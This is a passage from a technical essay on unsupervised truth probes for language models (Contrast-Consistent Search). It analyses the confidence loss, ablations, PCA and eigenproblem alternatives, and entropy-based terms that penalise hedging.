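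The best constant depends on how much weight the confidence loss has. Burns and colleagues give both losses a weight of 1. If the confidence loss is multiplied by $\lambda$, the loss of a constant answer becomes $(2k-1)^2 + \lambda k^2$, which is smallest at

$$k = \frac{2}{4 + \lambda}, \qquad \text{with a loss of } \frac{\lambda}{4 + \lambda}.$$

| Weight on the confidence loss | Best constant answer | Its loss |
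|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The decisive pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have zero loss at every weight, so any positive weight on the confidence term stops a constant from being the best answer. With a weight of 0.1, though, the best constant has a loss of only 0.02, and a small amount of inconsistency elsewhere could outweigh that difference. A large weight raises the loss of constants but moves the best one towards 0, the trivial solution of the confidence loss. The benchmark of 0.2 applies only when the weights are equal, so a different weight requires recomputing it.

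The best constant lies below 0.5 because the confidence loss checks only whether an output is near 0. An output near 1 is just as confident but does not count. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason to want this downward bias, and they replace the confidence loss with a symmetric version,

$$\min(a,\; b,\; 1-a,\; 1-b)^2.$$

Constant answers of 0.4 and 0.6 now tie, each with a total loss of 0.2. Always answering 0.5 still costs 0.25.

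The correction makes no difference to pairs that sum to 1, because then $1-a = b$, but it does matter for incoherent pairs. For example, (0.9, 0.3) sums to 1.2, and its mirror image (0.1, 0.7) sums to 0.8. Both miss the consistency constraint by 0.2, but the original loss is 0.13 for the first and 0.05 for the second. The symmetric loss is 0.05 for both. Similarly, assigning probability 1 to both members of a pair gives a loss of 2 under the original version, twice the loss from assigning 0 to both, and the correction reduces it to 1.

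Farquhar and colleagues use the symmetric loss in all their experiments. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) applies the original loss to newer models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2. Values of the two losses are directly comparable only if the probes' outputs are nearly coherent.

### Confidence and the law of excluded middle

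Burns and colleagues suggest that the confidence loss can also be read as a second consistency property, the law of excluded middle, which they describe as "every statement must be either true or false". If they were right, the confidence loss would be another coherence constraint, and logic alone would rule out the hedge.

The uniform hedge, which assigns 0.5 to both A and not A, obeys the law of excluded middle. Under that law, "A or not A" is always true, so its probability must be 1. Since A and not A cannot both be true, this probability is the sum of their probabilities, and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The consistency loss already enforces this sum. A smaller sum would leave some probability for the case where neither is true, which the law forbids.

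The confidence loss can favour violating the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1. Assigning 0 to both treats both as false, yet gives a confidence loss of zero. The constant answer with the lowest total loss, 0.4 for both, is a milder violation that leaves a probability of 0.2 for "neither".

Burns and colleagues' gloss is closer to *bivalence*, the principle that every statement is either true or false and never both. Coherence includes this too, since each statement is either true or false in every possible world. But bivalence doesn't require anyone to be certain which. A coin under someone's hand has already landed heads or tails, and a person who hasn't looked should still give each a probability of 0.5.

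Deriving the confidence loss from bivalence requires applying bivalence to the probabilities themselves, so that they, like truth values, must be 0 or 1. A contrast pair has two possible worlds, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent answers are all the points on the line between them. The CCS loss is zero only at the two ends, and along the line it is highest at the midpoint, which is the uniform hedge.

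The earlier argument that some hedge always satisfies the constraints does not apply to the confidence loss, because it covers only linear constraints, which hold at the average of the worlds whenever they hold in every world. The confidence loss depends on the smaller of the two probabilities, which is 0 in both worlds but 0.5 at their average. It can therefore penalise the hedge without penalising either world, but only because it also penalises every other coherent answer between them.

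A better defence of the term is that Burns and colleagues intend CCS for questions with well-defined answers. If a language model represents a definite answer to each question, a probe that reads those answers should give outputs near 0 or 1, so it is sensible to prefer such outputs. But the assumption that the model represents a definite answer will be false for some questions.

### When 0.5 is correct

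Suppose the question is "A fair coin was tossed. Did it land heads?" and we know nothing else. The correct probability is 0.5 for both "Yes" and "No". The CCS loss ranks the possible answers in the opposite order from the Brier score averaged over the two equally likely outcomes.

| Outputs (a, b) | CCS loss | Expected Brier score for "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.41 |
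| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.50 |

The problem also affects probabilities other than 0.5. Levinstein and Herrmann observe that changing a probe's outputs from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01 lowers its loss, regardless of the probability the language model assigns to the statement. If the real probability is 0.6, the change lowers the CCS loss from 0.16 to 0.0001 but worsens the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.39. They conclude that the outputs can at best show which statements a model represents as true, not the probabilities it assigns to them.

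They also note that the CCS loss is not a strictly proper scoring rule, and that training with one would require the actual truth values. The improper rule discussed earlier, the plain distance between forecast and outcome, rewards a forecaster for exaggerating towards rain when the chance of rain is 0.6. The CCS loss is even less discriminating, because it scores certainty of rain and certainty of no rain equally well.

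Training cannot push each question's outputs to an extreme separately, because all the questions share the same weights. If the activations for the coin question are near the boundary, its outputs may stay near 0.5 while those for other questions move towards 0 and 1. Penalising correct uncertainty is likely to do more harm when many of the training questions are uncertain, because the easiest way to reduce the loss may then be to separate the pairs by a feature other than truth.

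Levinstein and Herrmann suggest studying this with prompts that describe chance events. One prompt describes an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, and the probe assesses the statement "The ball drawn is purple", whose correct probability is 0.4. With many such prompts, a researcher could compare the probe's outputs with the known chances. The correct probabilities for the statement and its negation, 0.4 and 0.6, give a CCS loss of 0.16.

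Fry and colleagues have some evidence that the outputs of trained probes do not work as probabilities. They trained probes on the encoder and decoder of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, and tested them on the yes-no questions of the BoolQ dataset. The encoder probe gave far more confident outputs than the decoder probe, but its accuracy was 52 percent, compared with 98 percent for the decoder probe. Fry and colleagues recommend that researchers stop interpreting CCS outputs as probabilities.

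### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, whose tasks range from judging the sentiment of reviews to choosing the more plausible ending of a story. They used 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60 percent of them and tested on the rest.

They compared CCS with two other methods. *Calibrated zero-shot* picks the answer to which the language model gives the higher probability, after shifting the threshold so that half the answers fall on each side. The other is a probe trained with labels, which they treated as a ceiling on performance.

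| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean of these five | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

The means leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. CCS averages four points better than calibrated zero-shot, but most of that advantage comes from T5, where the difference is almost 13 points. On the other four models, the average advantage is just under two points. The labelled probe shows that the activations contained considerably more information than CCS recovered.

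CCS was also less sensitive to wording. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot. In another test, Burns and colleagues put absurdly wrong answers before each question. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8. This looks like evidence that the probe detects something more stable than the model's written answers. However, they found that correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may explain the drop better than the false content.

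Random probes are a better baseline for these figures than chance, because even a probe with random weights can do well on contrast pairs. Across three models and five datasets, Fry and colleagues found that untrained random probes averaged 64 percent and CCS 71 percent. The confidence loss may account for some of the seven-point difference, but the comparison can't show how much, since CCS trains with both losses together. *Ablations*, which remove one loss at a time, can separate their effects. Those in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) indicate that the confidence loss does more than prevent hedging.

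## What the confidence term changes in trained probes

If the confidence loss only stops a probe from answering 0.5 to everything, any other way of preventing that should work as well. An ablation can test this by training the probe without the confidence loss, training it again with another safeguard in its place, and comparing the accuracies. Training on the confidence loss alone then shows how much the consistency loss contributes.

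Stefan Schouten and Peter Bloem ran this experiment for *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. They trained each kind of probe from 30 random starting points on activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, Meta's 2023 open-weight model, using the symmetric confidence loss of Farquhar and colleagues. Their probes have no added constant, so the output for an activation $x$ is $\sigma(\theta \cdot x)$, where $\theta$ is the list of weights.

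### Blocking the hedge without the confidence loss

Such a probe outputs 0.5 whenever $\theta \cdot x$ is zero. This happens for every training statement when either all the weights are zero or $\theta$ points in a direction along which the training activations do not vary.

Small datasets make the second way easy. An activation in Llama-2-7b is a list of 4,096 numbers. Burns and colleagues usually train on 600 contrast pairs, which give 1,200 activations that can vary in at most 1,200 independent directions. That leaves at least 2,896 directions in which the training activations don't vary, and a probe that points along any of them answers 0.5 to every training statement, however large its weights are. Activations for new questions may vary along that direction, so the probe can give them definite answers that training did not shape.

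To block both routes, Schouten and Bloem fixed the length of $\theta$ at 1, so the weights could not shrink to zero, and used singular value decomposition to discard the directions in which the training activations do not vary. The table gives mean accuracy in percent on five datasets, three of simple factual statements and two of reviews.

| Dataset | Full CCS | Confidence loss only | Consistency loss only | Consistency loss only, both routes closed |
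|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 | 59 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 | 74 |
| Cities and countries | 99 | 98 | 70 | 67 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 | 64 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 | 58 |
| Mean | 95.6 | 93.8 | 65.4 | 64.4 |

Closing the two routes did not make up for the missing confidence loss. The mean fell by a point, which is small compared with the variation between starting points (standard deviations of 7 to 14 points). The safeguards themselves did no harm, because full CCS averaged 95.8 percent with both in place.

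Probes trained on the consistency loss alone had accuracies of 58 to 74 percent, with a mean about the same as that of Fry and colleagues' untrained probes. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger measured about 75 percent accuracy for random probes on some easy datasets. Those figures come from other models, so the comparison is rough. Still, there is little sign that this training taught the probes anything.

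The probes trained with only the confidence loss are more surprising, because nothing in their training rewarded opposite answers to the two versions of a question. This loss has a trivial solution, answering 0 to everything, but the design of Schouten and Bloem's probes happens to exclude it. The normalised activations average zero and the probes add no constant, so the values of $\theta \cdot x$ also average zero and cannot all be strongly negative. A probe with a constant might do much worse on the confidence loss alone.

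The result is also limited because Schouten and Bloem ran the ablation only on datasets where CCS already worked well. Full CCS averaged between 54 and 79 percent on four other datasets, and the table doesn't show what the confidence loss does there.

### Why the term helps

Schouten and Bloem conclude that the confidence loss does more than prevent the trivial solution. An invented example shows what their two safeguards leave open. Suppose two probes, both with weights of length 1, give these values for one contrast pair:

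| Direction | $\theta \cdot x$ for the two versions | Outputs | Consistency loss | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations vary little | 0.04 and 0.02 | 0.510 and 0.505 | 0.0002 | 0.24 |
| Activations vary a lot | 3 and −2 | 0.953 and 0.119 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

The first probe puts both versions on the same side of 0.5, so it has not separated them. It still has a much lower consistency loss than the second, because two outputs near 0.5 always sum to nearly 1. Neither safeguard rules it out, since its weights have length 1 and the activations vary slightly along its direction. Blocking the exact hedge therefore leaves many near-hedges with low consistency loss, but the confidence loss reverses the ranking of the two probes.

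When the confidence term discourages near-hedges, it seems to be serving its original purpose more thoroughly, since a near-hedge is still a hedge. Separately, the term also influences which direction the probe learns instead.

With the length of $\theta$ fixed, a probe can become more confident only by turning towards directions in which the activations are widely spread. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these directions. The *first principal component* is the direction of greatest spread, and each later component is the direction of greatest spread perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Schouten and Bloem measured how much of each trained probe's length lies within the first few components. On the film reviews, probes trained only for consistency had almost none of their length there, and adding the confidence loss increased the share. Probes trained only for confidence had an average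 cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first component alone, whereas two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.01.

One of two reasons Schouten and Bloem give for why widely spread directions should give better answers is the way contrast pairs are built. After normalisation, the two versions of a question should differ in little besides truth, so truth is often among the first components, especially at the answer token.

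Their other reason is that consistency means little unless it is measured against the scale of the values. In the table above, the first probe's values add up to only 0.06, but that is as large a sum as those values allow. The second probe's values add up to 1, which is small for values of 3 and −2. Schouten and Bloem argue that a probe's values should have a sum that is small *relative* to the spread along its direction. The confidence loss approximates this crudely by steering the probe away from directions with little spread. It would penalise a probe with values of 0.04 and −0.04 almost as heavily as the hedge, even though that probe is perfectly consistent in the relative sense.

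### When the prominent feature is not truth

The preference for spread helps only if truth is one of the more prominent features in the activations. It seems not to be in *COPA*, a dataset where the task is to pick the more likely cause or effect of an event. CCS averaged 59 percent accuracy there at the answer token. Schouten and Bloem used a method they derived from CCS and found that the most contrast-consistent direction mostly separated unpleasant outcomes from pleasant ones. For the sentence "The host served dinner to his guests", this direction put "His guests went hungry" at one end and "His guests were gracious" at the other. The second direction the method found predicted the correct answer 70 percent of the time, so the model represented something closer to truth, but less prominently.

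Canavan and colleagues found the same problem in real political statements. Each statement in their dataset has a label for factual correctness and an unrelated one for political leaning. On Llama 3.1 8B, every method they tried, including CCS and PCA, tracked political leaning when the prompt was about leaning. When the prompt was about factual correctness, all of them still tracked leaning except a group of methods that combine many principal components.

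Truth can account for much less of the variation in a model's activations than other features do. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe's learned truth direction accounted for 1.0 percent of the variance in activations on one task and 0.7 percent on another. The perpendicular direction with the most variance accounted for 33 and 36 percent. These activations came from ordinary examples rather than contrast pairs, which are designed to make truth stand out. Even so, many features other than truth could satisfy a term that rewards spread.

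One remedy is to remove the competing features before training. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), group similar activations and normalise each group separately. When a distracting opinion was inserted in the prompt, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 56 to 77 percent.

### Principal components without the CCS loss

If the confidence loss works by steering probes towards widely spread directions, it may be possible to find such a direction without CCS. Burns and colleagues had already tried this. They subtracted one normalised activation from the other in each contrast pair, found the first principal component of these differences, and answered each question by the sign of its difference's projection onto that component. This method averaged 70.1 percent accuracy across their five main models, compared with 71.2 percent for CCS.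 On RoBERTa it did better than CCS (65.7 against 62.1 percent). The gap was largest on T0, which the averages leave out, with 65.3 percent for this method and 77.6 percent for CCS.

In 2023 the AI researcher Scott Emmons argued that the consistency loss may not matter very much. As Farquhar and colleagues summarise his argument, PCA is about 97 to 98 percent as effective as CCS, so contrast pairs and standard unsupervised learning account for much of CCS's effectiveness. Farquhar and colleagues largely agree. In their experiments CCS and PCA made similar predictions, and on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, PCA varied less from run to run than CCS.

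Schouten and Bloem's ablation points the same way, since probes without the consistency loss did nearly as well as full CCS. But PCA on contrast pairs is not free of consistency either. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the positions of a pair's two activations along some direction. PCA looks for the direction with the largest average of

$$(s^+ - s^-)^2 = (s^+)^2 + (s^-)^2 - 2\,s^+ s^-.$$

The first two terms are large when both positions are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when the positions have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. For example, positions of 3 and −2 give a total of 25, while 3 and 2 give 1. Schouten and Bloem credit this decomposition to Belrose and colleagues. The decomposition suggests that PCA and CCS perform alike partly because they reward similar things.

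PCA differs because large positions can make up for a lack of opposition. Positions of 10 and 1 give a squared difference of 81, more than the 36 from a balanced 3 and −3. This probably explains a failure that Schouten and Bloem observed when they took activations from the full stop after the answer instead of from the answer itself. The table shows accuracy in percent on the three datasets where PCA did much worse than CCS.

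| Dataset | CCS (median) | First component | Best of the first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92 | 56 | 94 (fourth) |
| Cities and countries | 98 | 51 | 97 (second) |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 53 | 92 (second) |

In each case a later component separated true from false about as well as CCS did, but some other feature varied more. CCS still found a good direction, presumably because its consistency loss penalized the more prominent one. So Emmons's argument holds for the average over the original datasets but fails where truth is not the most prominent difference within pairs.

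Averages can also hide large differences in both directions. In the experiments of Fry and colleagues, PCA averaged 73 percent and CCS 71. But on news topics with DeBERTa, PCA reached 82.5 percent while CCS was at chance. On Amazon reviews with UnifiedQA's decoder, CCS reached 94 percent and PCA 77. Someone without labels would not know which method to trust on a new dataset.

Methods with similar accuracies can still find different directions. Fry and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of only 0.17 between the PCA and CCS directions, which is an angle of about 80 degrees. Roger found a possible explanation by training CCS probes one after another, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On most datasets, more than 20 such probes had similar accuracy. For UnifiedQA, accuracy fell only from 92 to 91 percent when the probe could not use the first direction CCS had found.

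### The Midpoint-Displacement loss

Fry and colleagues made the trade-off between spread and consistency explicit. Their Midpoint-Displacement loss, the alternative to CCS mentioned earlier, is

$$L = (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_d^2 + \lambda\,\sigma_m^2,$$

again with weights of length 1. Here $\sigma_d^2$ is the average of $(s^+ - s^-)^2$, the squared separation of each pair. The other quantity, $\sigma_m^2$, is the average of $(s^+ + s^-)^2$, which is zero when every pair is centred on zero. The number $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the balance. At $\lambda = 0$ only separation counts, and the loss is equivalent to PCA on the differences. At $\lambda = 1$ only the midpoints count, and any direction without spread is a perfect solution, just as it is for the consistency loss.

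The directions most similar to those of CCS came from values of $\lambda$ between 0.90 and 0.99, so CCS chooses a direction much like a method that weights the midpoints at least nine times as heavily as the separation. This complicates the view that CCS is essentially PCA, although the two may have similar accuracy.

When Fry and colleagues instead chose $\lambda$ for accuracy, the new loss averaged 75.6 percent, against 71.1 for CCS. They call this result tentative, with good reason. They picked $\lambda$ separately for each model and dataset by checking accuracy on the training questions, which requires labels. About two-thirds of the total gain comes from two of the twenty combinations, DeBERTa on news topics and the UnifiedQA encoder on BoolQ. In both, they used the labels to select $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the midpoints and reduces the method to PCA. PCA with no tuning was only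 2.4 points behind the tuned loss on average.

### Outputs near 0.5 can still rank answers

The Midpoint-Displacement loss never uses probabilities, but it still finds accurate probes. An ordinary CCS probe can also be accurate when its probabilities look uninformative. The UnifiedQA decoder probe was highly accurate, though its outputs were clustered tightly around 0.5. Anyone looking only at those outputs would have concluded that it was hedging and preferred the encoder probe, which was barely better than chance.

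The answer depends only on which of a pair's two outputs is larger, and the gap between them depends mostly on the length of the weight vector, as Schouten and colleagues note. A probe that hedges exactly gives two equal outputs on every question, so neither is larger.

Researchers should check how a probe ranks answers before calling it uninformative. They can do some of this without labels. If the probe gives both versions in every pair the same output, it is hedging. If the outputs differ slightly, researchers can train several probes from different starting points and see whether they rank the versions the same way on new questions. Two probes that disagree on every question also count as agreeing, because the CCS loss does not determine which side means "true". A ranking that changes at random from run to run is probably noise.

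With labels, one can measure a probe's accuracy or its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Making every output more confident by the same factor changes neither measure. It does change the Brier score, which can make an accurate probe look useless. Suppose a probe gives 0.51 to the answer it prefers and is right 97.8 percent of the time. Its Brier score is about 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 0.5. If larger weights raised every 0.51 to 0.978, the score would fall to about 0.02 with the same answers. But the right level of confidence can't be determined from the probe's unlabelled outputs.

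## Other terms that penalise hedging, and how to choose among them

The confidence loss uses the smaller of two probabilities, so it doesn't work when a probe scores "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy" together. It also favours widely spread directions in the activations, whether or not they track truth. Researchers have proposed several other ways to penalise hedging, the oldest of them decades before today's language models. None needs labels in its basic form, but each still allows a trivial solution of its own, so the choice depends largely on which of these solutions the dataset makes easy to reach.

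### Entropy and scoring-rule terms

For sets of related statements, Hess and Levine suggest training probes on the sum of an incoherence term and an indecisiveness term. The incoherence term is the distance from the probe's answers $q$ to the nearest coherent list, $p^*$. If the distance is twice the squared difference, a statement and its negation give exactly $(a+b-1)^2$, the consistency loss of CCS. The indecisiveness term depends only on $p^*$:

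$$\max\{H(\pi) : \pi \text{ produces } p^*\}, \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_{\omega}\pi(\omega)\ln\pi(\omega).$$

Here $\pi$ is a distribution over possible worlds and $H$ is its *entropy*, which is zero when one world has all the weight and $\ln N$ when $N$ worlds share it equally.

| Answers for "warm", "rainy", "warm and rainy" | Indecisiveness |
|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.25), the uniform hedge | 1.39 |
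| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 |
| (1, 0.5, 0.5), sure of warmth but not of rain | 0.69 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 |

Using the maximum entropy matters when several distributions fit the probe's answers. Suppose a probe gives 0.5 to "warm" and 0.5 to "rainy", and nobody asks about the combination. The entropy is 0.69 if warmth and rain always occur together and 1.39 if they are independent. The term uses 1.39, so it doesn't reward the probe for connections that its answers don't express.

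Measuring the entropy of the corrected answers also avoids a side effect of the confidence loss, which is zero when a probe outputs 0 for both a statement and its negation. If a probe gives the same output for both, the nearest coherent answers are 0.5 and 0.5, so the entropy term has its highest possible value, 0.69, whatever the constant. Only the incoherence term then distinguishes one constant from another, and the best constant is 0.5 instead of the 0.4 favoured with the confidence loss.

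With the three weather statements, however, a probe can get a perfect total by always answering 0. Those answers are coherent and fully decisive, since they describe a day that is neither warm nor rainy. The probe would do just as well by giving the answers for any other single world every day.

Entropy is also an expected score. It is the logarithmic score, $\ln(1/\pi(\omega))$ for the world that occurs, averaged as if $\pi$ were correct. Hess and Levine therefore suggest substituting other proper scoring rules. With the Brier score and one yes-no question, the term becomes $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.9. A forecaster who is always 90 percent sure expects a score of 0.09, and would actually score 0.81 if every answer were wrong. The term uses the expected score, so it needs no outcomes and cannot detect mistakes. (Where Hess and Levine introduce this version, they write the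 logarithmic score without its minus sign. Anyone who copies that line will reward hedging.)

They also suggest rewarding distance from the least decisive coherent answers, which are the uniform hedge when decisiveness is measured by entropy. Unlike the entropy version, this reward has the flaw of favouring worlds that are farther from the hedge. In the weather example, the squared distance from (0.5, 0.5, 0.25) is 1.06 for the warm and rainy world, (1, 1, 1), and 0.56 for each of the other three. A probe would get the best possible score by predicting a warm and rainy day every time.

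### Noise as a substitute for a decisiveness term

Hess and Levine also argue that a separate term might be unnecessary if the incoherence measure is based on *KL divergence*, which for probabilities $p$ and $q$ of one statement is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Suppose a probe aims at the coherent answers $p$ and $1-p$, but its sigmoid inputs contain independent random noise with standard deviation $S$. The sigmoid has slope $p(1-p)$ at those answers, so each output has a variance of about $S^2p^2(1-p)^2$, and the sum of the two outputs has twice that. Near coherent answers, the KL measure is roughly the squared error of the sum divided by $4p(1-p)$. The expected incoherence is therefore

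$$\frac{2S^2p^2(1-p)^2}{4p(1-p)} = \frac{S^2p(1-p)}{2}.$$

With $S = 1$, this is 0.125 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.045 at $p = 0.9$. The value is lower for decisive answers because the sigmoid is flatter near its ends and passes on less of the noise.

$S$ is fixed in the argument, but in a linear probe the noise comes through the weights. A probe whose weights and constant are all zero has no noise, outputs exactly 0.5 and 0.5, and has zero loss.

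Multiplying the weights by a factor $t$ multiplies both the signal and the noise by $t$. For a probe that starts with a sigmoid input of 1 and noise of 0.1, the loss rises from 0 at $t = 0$ to about 0.002 at $t = 2.4$, then falls back towards 0 as the answers become extreme. Training would therefore shrink the weights of a probe below the peak until it answers 0.5 to everything, and would only make a probe more decisive if it started beyond the peak.

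The ordinary squared consistency loss gives the same incentive more strongly. Its expected value under this noise is $2S^2p^2(1-p)^2$, which falls from 0.125 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.016 at $p = 0.9$. But the probes that Schouten and Bloem trained on that loss alone averaged only 65 percent accuracy, so noise seems too weak an incentive to replace a decisiveness term.

### Relative consistency

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem replace the confidence loss with a comparison. As before, let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the positions of a pair's two activations along some direction. A truth direction should give positions whose sum is small relative to their own size. One can make that comparison by subtraction or by division, and they try both, calling the first *difference-relative contrast* (DRC) and the second *ratio-relative contrast* (RRC):

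$$\text{DRC} = \sum\left[(s^+ + s^-)^2 - (s^+)^2 - (s^-)^2\right] = 2\sum s^+s^-,$$

$$\text{RRC} = \frac{\sum(s^+ + s^-)^2}{\sum\left[(s^+)^2 + (s^-)^2\right]}.$$

Lower is better for both DRC and RRC. DRC requires a direction of length 1. RRC ranges from 0 for exact opposites to 2 for identical positions. The table compares them with PCA's squared difference, for which higher is better.

| Positions of a pair | PCA | DRC | RRC |
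|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 and 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0016 | 1.8 |
| 0.04 and −0.04 | 0.0064 | −0.0032 | 0 |
| 3 and −3 | 36 | −18 | 0 |
| 10 and 1 | 81 | 20 | 1.2 |

PCA rates the last row best, where both versions lie on the same side. DRC and RRC rate that row poorly, and also the near-hedge in the first row, even though its sum is tiny. They differ on the second row, which RRC rates as highly as the third because RRC does not depend on spread.

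Ignoring spread is risky with small datasets. With 600 contrast pairs and 4,096 dimensions, it is usually possible to find a direction that puts the training activations in almost any chosen positions. RRC can then reach 0 for every labelling that includes at least one "yes" and one "no", so it needs more activations than dimensions, or some way of discarding dimensions first. This problem affects DRC less because a direction with little spread cannot score far below zero.

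Both are *eigenproblems*, a standard type of matrix problem that a computer can solve directly, so the result doesn't depend on random starting weights. On the three datasets where PCA did badly at the full stop after the answer, DRC and RRC reached 93 to 99 percent accuracy, about the same as CCS. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, CCS ranged from 49 to 90 percent at the answer token depending on its starting weights, with a median of 86, while DRC got 82 and RRC 73. On COPA and on RTE, another inference dataset, DRC and RRC both got 50 to 53 percent.

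DRC also provides a diagnostic. It returns a list of perpendicular directions, each with an *eigenvalue* that measures how contrast-consistent it is. If the first eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the pairs differ consistently in one feature. Schouten and Bloem found this pattern for Amazon reviews, whereas COPA had two prominent eigenvalues and SNLI had a diffuse spread. CCS was unreliable on the datasets where the eigenvalues were diffuse, so someone without labels can treat diffuse eigenvalues as a sign that CCS may be unreliable. The eigenvalues do not identify the feature, though. On COPA, it took labels to show that the second direction was closer to truth than the first.

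Even an exactly opposed feature can be irrelevant to truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* describes how this could happen when half the prompts end in "banana" and half in "shed". The word is the same in both versions of a question, so it should cancel out. But suppose the model also represents a combined feature, which is 1 if exactly one of "Yes" and "banana" is present and 0 otherwise. The two versions have values 0 and 1 for "banana" prompts, and 1 and 0 for "shed" prompts. Subtracting each version's average of 0.5 leaves (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The values in each pair are exact opposites, with an RRC of 0, but which value is positive depends only on the random word. With such words in the prompts, CCS averaged 53 percent accuracy and PCA 51, and normalising by cluster raised them to 77 and 81.

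A team at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, had already built a more general eigenproblem called VINC-S. The name stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. The method looks for the direction $w$ of length 1 that maximises

$$w^\top(\alpha A_{\text{conf}} + \beta A_{\text{inv}} + \gamma A_{\text{cons}} + \sigma A_{\text{sup}})\,w.$$

The first matrix rewards spread across questions, and the second penalises differences between paraphrases of the same statement. The third rewards opposite positions for a statement and its negation, the quantity DRC uses. The last rewards distance between the averages of labelled true and false examples, and setting $\sigma$ to zero removes it. Paraphrase invariance excludes features of wording, but not features of meaning such as sentiment.

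The EleutherAI team tested VINC-S on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the prompt mentions "Bob" and to answer correctly when it mentions "Alice". They trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. With one set of prompt templates, the best settings had an AUROC of 0.648 averaged over all layers, compared with 0.630 for supervision alone and 0.611 for an equal mix of variance and negative covariance. The best settings all included the variance term and left out negative covariance, which the team judged harmful based on these averages.

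This is in tension with the case for relative consistency, since the useful term was the one Schouten and Bloem want to neutralise. But the effects were small, the team considers the project's empirical side "largely unsuccessful", and the test measured transfer to contexts where the model gives wrong answers. Neither result settles whether to reward spread.

### Information maximisation

Clustering researchers met a similar problem when they tried to train classifiers without labels. Bridle, Heading and MacKay (1991), in *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'*, wanted outputs that were "decisive" about each input and "fair" to the available classes. They proposed maximising

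$$H(\text{mean } p) - \text{mean } H(p).$$

The first part is the entropy of the average answer, which is largest when the classes are equally common. The second is the average entropy of the individual answers, which is smallest when each is certain. The difference is the *mutual information* between inputs and outputs. According to *Discriminative Entropy Clustering* (2023), such losses are still commonly used for unsupervised and weakly supervised training.

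Any constant answer, whether 0.5, 0.9 or "yes", scores 0 because the average answer is the same as each individual one. This is the lowest possible score. If half the answers are a confident "yes" and half a confident "no", the score is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the maximum for two classes. The term therefore excludes constant answers more thoroughly than the confidence loss, under which answering "yes" to everything can be optimal.

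It achieves this by assuming that the classes are balanced. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" to 90 of 100 questions. The true answers are completely confident, but they score only

$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.33.$$

Any even split between "yes" and "no" scores 0.69, but its accuracy can be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. In the best case, it labels the ten real "no" answers correctly and mislabels 40 others.

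Gomes, Krause and Perona (2010), in *Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization*, allow for unequal classes by replacing the preference for balance with a reference distribution $D$:

$$-\text{mean } H(p) - \text{KL}(\text{mean } p \,\|\, D).$$

The table applies both versions to the example, with $D$ set to 90 percent "yes".

| Answers | Balanced version | With the 90/10 proportions |
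|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | −1.20 |
| Always 0.9 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Always "yes" | 0 | −0.11 |
| Any confident 50/50 split | 0.69 | −0.51 |
| The true answers | 0.33 | 0 |
| Any other confident 90/10 split | 0.33 | 0 |

The true answers now get the best score, but so does every other confident split in the same proportions, and answering "yes" to everything scores only 0.11 worse. The correct proportions are also information about the labels, so using them makes the method partly supervised. Guessing the proportions avoids this, but the method then favours splits that match the guess.

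Exactly half of the statements in contrast pairs are true, so one could apply the term to the statements instead of the answers. Pooling the two versions this way stops the term from wrongly favouring balanced answers, but the term then no longer excludes one of the constant solutions it was meant to exclude. For coherent outputs, the average over both versions is 0.5 whatever the answers are, so the fairness part is constant and a probe that answers "yes" to every question gets the full 0.69.

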